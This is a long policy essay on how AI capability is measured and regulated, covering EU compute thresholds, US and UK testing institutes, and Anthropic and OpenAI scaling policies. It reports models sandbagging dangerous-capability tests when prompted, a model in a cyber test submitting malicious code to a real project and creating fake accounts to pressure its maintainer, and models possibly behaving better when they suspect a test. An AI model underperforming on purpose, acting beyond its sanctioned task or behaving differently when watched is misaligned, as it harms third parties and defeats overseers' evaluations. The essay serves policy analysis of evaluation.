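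DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the gap can be. It was the basis for R1, the reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Training it took less than a tenth of the computing used for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July 2024. In DeepSeek's own comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, and the Llama model scored 88.6%. On 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2% and the Llama model 73.8%. DeepSeek has an interest in these results, and they may partly reflect more training on mathematics. Even so, the law presumes that the Llama model, the weaker of the two, has high-impact capabilities, and it makes no such presumption about DeepSeek-V3.

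Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, widens the gap further. The Commission does not count the computing that went into the parent model, so a small model can have abilities that took far more than 10²⁵ operations to create. The count also excludes the computing a model uses when it answers, even though many models now solve harder problems if they reason for longer first.

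The threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, and some will use them to train models that are far from the most advanced. Those companies can contest the classification, but they have to prepare a case and meet the extra duties until they win.

The Commission acknowledges the problem in its guidelines, which call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The phrase comes from its explanation of a second threshold, 10²³ operations, which helps to determine whether a model is general-purpose. Judgment can override that number too, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. To justify the lower threshold, the Commission lists the training compute of eight existing models. One with 600 million parameters took more operations than one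 with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The list has no capability scores, so it supports the claim that 10²³ is typical of such models but doesn't show what they can do.

### Two reviews of benchmarks

The obvious fix is to measure capability directly. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, and benchmarks should supplement the computing threshold. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have examined whether benchmarks could do this.

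In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They began with a well-known 2021 critique, followed its references and the later papers that cited it, and did the same for each relevant paper they found. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, from poor documentation to commercial pressure.

In one example, a program detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. In another, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a competition website had published before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. A separate study found that only 9 of 30 models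 came with a report on how far their training data overlapped with the test.

For a regulator, the most awkward finding is that a model can be made to underperform, or "sandbag", on selected tests. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a company that could avoid legal duties by scoring low would have reason to want low ones. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while still doing well on general ones. The EU's procedure is already open to this problem, because a company contesting its classification can submit its own benchmark results as evidence.

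The review can't show how common these faults are, because its authors looked for criticism and left out most papers that introduce or use benchmarks. They also found the nine groups hard to separate, since a test written only in English, for instance, could belong to at least three. The review by Bean and colleagues gives a better idea of frequency, because its 29 reviewers assessed benchmarks from leading conferences against a single list of questions. But they judged only what the published papers reported, so a careful test reported in little detail would look bad. Neither review has much information about the private tests that companies and governments run before a release.

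Eriksson and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't get the assurances they want from benchmarks alone, or even primarily from benchmarks. They think regulators need a standard way to decide which benchmarks to trust, but they don't call for a single official one. They also criticize the existing threshold, citing the AI researcher Sara Hooker's point that newer techniques can raise a model's abilities with less training compute.

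### The case for an early and crude number

Given these faults, the computing threshold looks more reasonable. Nobody can run a benchmark on a model that doesn't exist yet, but a company has to reserve its chips months ahead. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' reasoning that training takes considerable planning, so companies can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. The Commission asks them to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. This gives the Commission time to prepare, which a test of the finished model could not do.

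The count is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can instruct a model to fail a test, but it can't easily hide several weeks of computation on 10,000 chips from an inspector who has the records. Defenders can also argue that regulators use the count only to select models for closer study, not to judge whether they are safe, so it can be crude if later steps correct its mistakes.

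The strength of that defence depends on the kind of mistake. A company with an ordinary model above the threshold has good reason to complain, so the Commission will hear about it. But a company with a very capable model below the threshold has no reason to draw attention to it, so the Commission has to find it on its own. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. With so few people, the Commission needs a filter that takes little work to apply, but it may also miss capable models that fall below the threshold.

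When the Commission published the guidelines, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said they provided "legal certainty", as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports. A company that plans to use 10²⁶ operations knows it will be over the threshold. A company near the threshold is less certain because of the 30% margin, and one well below it may still be designated on seven unweighted criteria. The guidelines therefore give the most certainty to the largest developers, which already had little reason to doubt that the law was meant for them.

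California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a computing threshold but leaves less room for judgment. The threshold is part of the law's definition of a frontier model, so a company can't exempt a model above it by arguing that the model is harmless, and officials can't add a model below it. It is set at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so the law would not cover Llama 3.1 405B. The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

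### Why the Commission wanted a number

Porter's theory fits the European threshold in some ways. The Commission regulates companies that are rich enough to challenge it, and its guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. When the Commission rejects a company's arguments, it must give reasons, let the company respond to a draft and show it the file. An official who had to defend an opinion about which models are "most advanced" would be in much the same position as an Army engineer facing the railroads' lawyers, whereas a count the company made itself is far easier to defend.

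But the Commission gave up less discretion than the Corps of Engineers did, since it can exempt a model above the threshold and designate one below it. It also had practical reasons to use a number, which would apply even if everyone trusted it. According to the guidelines, a precise list of capabilities wasn't feasible, and many developers, some of them small, needed a condition they could check easily.

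The Commission's decision to keep a proxy that it calls imperfect also doesn't show whether it wants accuracy or only a defensible number. An agency that only wanted a defensible number would keep the proxy, but so would one that wanted accuracy and had read Eriksson and colleagues on the problems with benchmarks. The law already allows the Commission to adopt a benchmark. If somebody develops one that predicts harm well and is hard to fake, whether the Commission adopts it will be better evidence of its motives.

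CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. The Victorian actuaries had hoped for something similar when they proposed private understandings with the government. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies still complain that the technical distinctions are hard to interpret, according to CADE, so the numbers have not ended the argument over whom the law covers.

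### Scores and reasons in the Code of Practice

The Act sets no passing score for models above the threshold. Companies can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

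The Code requires companies to evaluate their models by methods at least as good as the state of the art, which may include question sets, benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. During development, companies also run lighter, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as each time training compute grows by a set amount. They divide each risk into tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do, much like the thresholds some AI companies had already set for themselves. Each company defines its own tiers, so two companies could put the same model in different tiers.

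Scores matter most when a new model resembles an older one that the company has already shown to be safe enough. If the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company has no other reason to expect more danger, it may treat the new model as similarly safe and skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. Here too, a low score saves the company work. The Code partly guards against misleadingly low scores by requiring testers to draw out a model's full abilities. The company must also consider differences in design and safeguards that the benchmarks might miss.

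To justify releasing a model, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or words, and leaves a safety margin for what its tests could have missed. It then explains to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. A benchmark result can support the explanation, but no particular score determines whether the company may release the model.

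This suits rare disasters better than a pass mark would, because nobody has the data on outcomes needed to set one. It also demands much more of the AI Office. Any official can see that 1.08 is greater than 1, but only an expert can tell whether a company's tests of whether its model would help with biological weapons were hard enough. The Commission admits in its guidelines that the field of outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. Until that changes, it will often have to judge a company's reasoning on evidence the company selected.

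## US and British AI institutes: test results without power to regulate

The American and British governments have institutes that test AI models, but unlike the European Commission, these institutes cannot fine AI companies or restrict their models. The American institute, named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026, is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. NIST, under an earlier name, supplied the tests for DARPA's speech program. The British institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation within the government's science and technology department.

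### Tests by permission

CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the company agrees. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It needs no permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer has published the files needed to run it. Abdu and Jacobs quote a policy paper that describes such institutes as "not technically able to regulate". The institutes do research, evaluate models and inform rule-makers.

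An institute like this can change what happens only by persuading somebody with more power, who won't act on a result if they think the test is poor. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after AISI reported that an OpenAI model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

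DARPA funded laboratories, so it could make them take its tests. CAISI has no such power over OpenAI or Google, and a company that thinks the tests are unfair can stop cooperating. This gives CAISI a strong reason to test well, but also a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies whose models it wants to test.

CAISI's testing work did not protect it from intervention by its own government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the officials carried out a new executive order. The Brennan Center says the order made three other bodies, including the National Security Agency,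 responsible for setting up classified tests.

Politicians of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish if possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the block on reports. NIST still published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model, in July. But by November the centre had again stopped publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, no permanent head, and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own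 offices. Some critics feared that this would distort the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money.

Porter's weak experts used numbers to defend themselves against outsiders. CAISI had the numbers, but its superiors could stop it from publishing them.

### An American score for a Chinese model

Shortly before the pause, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Its main finding was that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind those of the leading American models. CAISI tested four models on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives the results for three of the models.

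| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
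| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results by a method from exam scoring, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version, a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

It put the models' abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model that scores 200 points higher has a 75% chance. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 got 999, DeepSeek V4 got 800, and GPT-5.4 mini got 749. The 95% margins of error on these scores run from 27 to 46 points. The gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini is about as large as the margin of error on that gap, so the two may be equally able.

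DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The time DeepSeek would need to catch up with GPT-5.5 could differ from this eight-month lag, because it depends on how quickly DeepSeek improves from now on.

CAISI states no margin of error for its eight-month figure. Sampling error would probably not change it much. Scores rose by roughly 200 points in the about six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so an error of 28 points amounts to less than a month. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On those DeepSeek selected for its own report, its model matched American models that were only about two months old.

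Opus 4.6's whole lead over DeepSeek V4 comes from three benchmarks, which test hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting programs in another programming language (PortBench). On the other six, DeepSeek V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 87.2%. CAISI used 16 benchmarks to estimate the trend over time, but if only these nine counted, those three would carry half the weight, because CAISI weighted the five fields equally. The mathematics contests are little help in ranking the models, because all four scored at least 90% on each.

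The formula also assumes that a single ability explains every result. If so, Opus 4.6 should have about three times DeepSeek V4's odds of success on any task, yet it did worse on all three mathematics contests. When models have different strengths, their overall ranking depends partly on how much weight each test gets.

CAISI had good reasons to rely on the tests that DeepSeek left out. PortBench is not public and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks have had only limited exposure, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on either. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to make sure it was running the model properly. These precautions suggest it wanted an accurate answer. But keeping a test secret to make cheating harder also prevents outsiders from rerunning it or checking it for bad questions.

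The scores support the claim of an American lead, since GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 on eight benchmarks and tied on the ninth. The scores support the eight-month figure less strongly, and they don't support much broader claims. After CAISI compared earlier DeepSeek models with American ones in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report clearly showed American dominance, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. A buyer who doesn't need the best model might still prefer DeepSeek V4. In the 2026 results, it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

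The government also decides what CAISI compares, and fixed scoring rules do not limit that choice. For an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured censorship and found a great deal in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 has no censorship results. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told CAISI to study censorship.

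### What NIST thinks a score can support

NIST's main guidance on these tests is AI 800-2, a draft released for comment in January 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose. Researchers at Princeton University noted in their comments that the draft concentrates on what models can do. They wanted it to treat reliability as a separate aim, since a model can be accurate on average and still be unreliable.

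The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which both institutes' governments belong, based its July 2026 guidance partly on this draft. Under the guidance, evaluators should define the ability they want to measure before they start, because the definition limits what they can later claim. They should then write down how the benchmark relates to the evaluation's purpose. A benchmark may measure the ability directly, be conceptually related to it, or predict a later outcome.

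PortBench directly measures whether a model can rewrite a certain kind of program. Its connection to general software engineering is conceptual, and an evaluator would have to argue for it from knowledge of what engineers do. A claim that PortBench predicts which country's software industry will do better would need evidence about industries, which CAISI doesn't have or claim to have. The International Network also advises evaluators to measure the parts of a compound ability separately. CAISI's table does this, but CAISI derived the eight months from a single score for each model.

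A second NIST document, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how to estimate "generalized accuracy", or accuracy on questions beyond those in the test. The pharmacy regulator needed such an estimate, because repeating the same 200 questions could not show how the chatbot would do on others. NIST finds that its statistical models often measure the uncertainty in such estimates more precisely than current techniques. The statistical models can't correct for a test made up of the wrong kind of question, as the regulator's was.

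### A break-in and an interpretation

Two British reports from late 2026 rest on very different evidence. The first, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking.

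Twelve successes in twelve runs show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on that network is at least about 78%. A single unaided break-in is enough to prove the most important claim, that a model can do it. An outsider with access to the network and the model could check the result by repeating the runs. The test conditions are more open to dispute than the result, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The success rate against a company with alert staff could be much lower. The advice to reassess defences is still reasonable, since it depends on what such models can do and not on an exact rate.

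The second report followed an accident. In July 2026 AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no harm resulted. A score for retrieving the data would not have recorded any of these actions.

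An outsider can check part of the result by counting. Submitted code and fake accounts leave records, so anyone with the logs and an agreed definition of an unsanctioned action could check the figure of nine. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

AISI also investigated why the model had behaved like this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations, read the model's written reasoning and asked it about the limits of its task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

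Evaluators can count how often a model attacks in a simulation, but deciding whether its grounds are "invalid" takes judgment, as reading brain waves does. The model's written reasoning also may not be the real cause of what it did. An outsider can test such a judgment by reading the same transcripts separately. Anthropic's own analysis, published the same day, was a partial check of this kind, though Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both teams found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected a test.

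AISI published an account of the accident in August, even though its own decision to allow internet access had made the accident possible. Pallett had been equally open about the faults in DARPA's speech tests. AISI also had a self-interested reason to publish, because the people the model had targeted could have made the accident public first.

### Borrowed standing

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations are given the standing of formal standards without justification. They start from NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. Their argument has four premises.

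1. Formal standards earn acceptance because experts and affected groups agree on them through set procedures, such as votes and rules for balanced representation.
2. In other fields, an evaluation checks whether something meets an agreed standard. In AI, evaluations come first and stand in for the standard.
3. AI evaluations go through no such procedure. People release them ad hoc, with little concern for conflicts of interest, and there are so many that a company can choose the ones that suit it.
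4. Companies and officials nevertheless speak of evaluations as though they were standards.

They conclude that evaluations give self-regulation undeserved legitimacy. Authority then passes from experts in fields such as privacy and civil rights to AI experts, and political choices look technical.

The first premise describes standards at their best. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that critics have long complained about industry's influence, and that since about the 1980s small groups of companies have written standards without wide consultation. Companies also made up more than half of the drafters of China's formal chatbot standard.

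The second fits CAISI fairly well. It was comparing Chinese and American models in 2025, before NIST had drafted its guidance on how to run such tests, and there is still no agreed level of hacking ability that requires a response. But no company gains or loses a legal right through a CAISI score, so the score replaces a standard only when somebody treats it as one.

NIST's practice partly contradicts the third premise. It took comments on AI 800-2 for 60 days, and the respondents included civil rights groups, which replied in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NIST held another consultation, on a separate evaluation framework, from August to October (NIST, 2026). But these consultations fall well short of consensus, since NIST chooses which comments to accept, and it did not plan to publish those on AI 800-2.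 It also asked only about method, while the government still decided what to compare.

Neither institute sells AI models, so both have less of a conflict of interest than a company that tests its own product. But they are not entirely free of companies' influence. OpenAI developed FrontierScience, one of CAISI's nine benchmarks, and its own GPT-5.5 came first on it. There is no sign that this put DeepSeek V4, which tied for second place, at a disadvantage. If CAISI did settle on its benchmarks in advance, it could not later pick the ones that suited it.

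The fourth premise is easy to confirm in America, where the government replaced "Safety" with "Standards" in the centre's name in 2025 and kept "Standards" when it renamed the centre in 2026. The premise is weaker for Britain, where AISI's first stated goal is to develop and run evaluations, and its name does not mention standards. AI experts also did not displace experts in the field when AISI designed its recent test networks, since AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre. Tests of child safety or discrimination would be a better example of the problem that worries Abdu and Jacobs.

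The best reply to Abdu and Jacobs is that people can come to trust a measurement because it is right. Nobody needs a vote of affected groups to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network, and a consensus process might take years, while new models arrive every few months. Abdu and Jacobs could rightly answer that someone still chose to test for hacking rather than discrimination, and that someone will decide how much hacking ability is too much. Their argument therefore applies mainly to decisions about what to test and what to do with the result, which NIST's consultations have covered least. It is much weaker against a finding that a rival laboratory could reproduce.

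The institutes' scores may not even confer much legitimacy. Members of Congress wanted to read CAISI's reports, which suggests they valued them, but the White House could still halt publication. According to Transformer, American vetting has little influence over real outcomes. If so, companies can't be gaining much legitimacy from it either.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would rely on people as well as scores by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It had one Republican backer in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, describes it alongside two rival proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their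 models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators working inside a company could learn things that no test score shows. Depending on how much access the law gave them, they might see which tests the staff had dropped, how a model behaved before its developers corrected it, or whether engineers believed their own safety report. They could also follow up an odd result the same day. CAISI, by contrast, sees only what its agreements with companies allow, and a company can end its agreement.

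But outsiders can't rerun an evaluator's opinion. Evaluators who share an office with the engineers they are judging would face the same suspicions as the pharmacy regulator's inspectors. They would also need enough skill to notice what a company doesn't want them to find, and people with that skill would be hard to pay for on CAISI's present budget. And if their judgment could block a release worth billions of dollars, the company's lawyers would ask how they had reached it. Porter would expect the evaluators to respond by writing down a rule, as the Army engineers did.

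## Anthropic and OpenAI: capability thresholds and the return of expert judgment

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which already employ their own. These employees test new models for dangerous abilities, and their findings help the company decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic expected tests to show clearly when a model had reached a threshold. Its models now pass most of those tests, and the company relies heavily on the judgment of its staff and outside experts.

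### How the two policies work

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It later described the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make dangerous weapons, for example, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research group GovAI, the company also promised to pause development if it couldn't have the safeguards ready in time.

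The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied more on numbers than later versions do. It specified tests in advance and called for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and the science of evaluation couldn't yet justify an exact buffer.

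Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, loosening its commitments further. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

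The current version, from July 2026, has four thresholds, covering help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of these risks is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

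OpenAI first published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of risk, including biological and chemical capabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it. One is that the danger be measurable, so a serious danger that nobody can measure could go untracked.

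The 2025 version also dropped persuasion as a tracked category, which OpenAI said didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the old framework's highest level of persuasion was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the new version seldom specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Like Anthropic, OpenAI made allowance for competition. It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

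GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied its highest cybersecurity level, Critical. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out, based on test results and expert assessments together. It expanded its testing and stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The threshold delayed the release, but OpenAI still released the model less than a month later, limiting its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

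### One threshold from definition to decision

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers never intended, and explain how it had reduced them.

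Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the staff used shorter tasks with pass marks because a researcher's job takes weeks of loosely defined work, which is hard to test. One task was to make a piece of AI software run faster. The pass mark was a 300-fold speedup, which the staff equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental set of tools, and less than half that with the standard set.

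| Step | What happened | What decided |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model must be able to replace an entry-level researcher | People chose the wording |
| Test | A 300-fold speedup stands for 40 hours of expert work | People chose the task and the mark |
| Result | 427-fold | A number |
| Interpretation | Most automated tests no longer help to rule out the danger | People |
| Survey | None of 16 employees thinks the model meets the definition | People, summarised as a number |
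| Review | A separate internal team criticises the findings | People |
| Decision | The model has not crossed the threshold | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive |

The speedup was above its mark, yet Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold. These findings are compatible because the marks were meant to rule out the danger by identifying models that clearly could not do a researcher's job. A model that reached them needed a closer look. Anthropic admitted that its case for placing this model below the threshold was weaker than for any previous model, and thought that near-future models would very probably cross it.

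### What a passed test leaves open

A test used to rule out a danger can't show that the danger exists. If any model able to replace a researcher could also speed up a program, then a model that fails to speed it up can't replace a researcher. But a model that succeeds might still be very bad at choosing what to work on.

A pass is stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability when fewer models without the ability also pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance before the test that a model has the ability, and that 99% of models with the ability would pass.

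| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |

The company learns almost nothing from a pass in the last row, because it started at 10%. Evaluators call such a test saturated. A fail would still be informative, but hardly any new model fails.

Anthropic has the same problem with biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But it doesn't think the passes prove that the risk is high. On one set of virology questions, experts averaged 22.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Slower studies have also been ambiguous, and by the time they end, the company has a stronger model.

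In one of those slower studies, experts wrote a laboratory protocol with a model's help. Reviewers then counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The number of failures falls as the time allowed rises, so the comparison can't show which model helped most. Anthropic acknowledges that the unequal conditions may explain some of the differences.

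Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 failures in this study would be an important warning. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it believed better reflected the difficulty of real laboratory work. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose average was well above both figures. But a future model will have to be considerably more helpful to trigger the warning, and outsiders have to trust that Anthropic was right to change the figure.

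In his essay on the system card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz suggests asking whether passing every test for an ability would show that a model has it. If not, the tests can never establish that a model is dangerous, and the company has to say what else would. Anthropic's later judgments on biology have become less certain. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

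### Asking the staff

When automated tests no longer settled whether a model had crossed the research threshold, Anthropic asked its employees. Claude Opus 4.5 had only just reached the marks on those tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports that none of 18 employees, all heavy users of it, thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the result of a later survey on Claude Mythos Preview.

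| Model | Date | Employees asked | Thought it could replace an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0, as Anthropic reported it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | 1 |

The employees who assessed Opus 4.6 considered what it might do within three months, with better tools. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They also made useful observations that no speedup figure could have supplied: the model had trouble managing a week of loosely defined work, understanding the company's priorities and finding simple solutions.

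METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the Opus 4.6 survey with access to unpublished material. Its strongest objection, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was to the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would still have been 0 of 16 if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%. METR also doubted, based on its own experiments on programmers' productivity, that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

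Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%, so the accurate result was 15 of 16, with one unclear. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer to a colleague than on a form.

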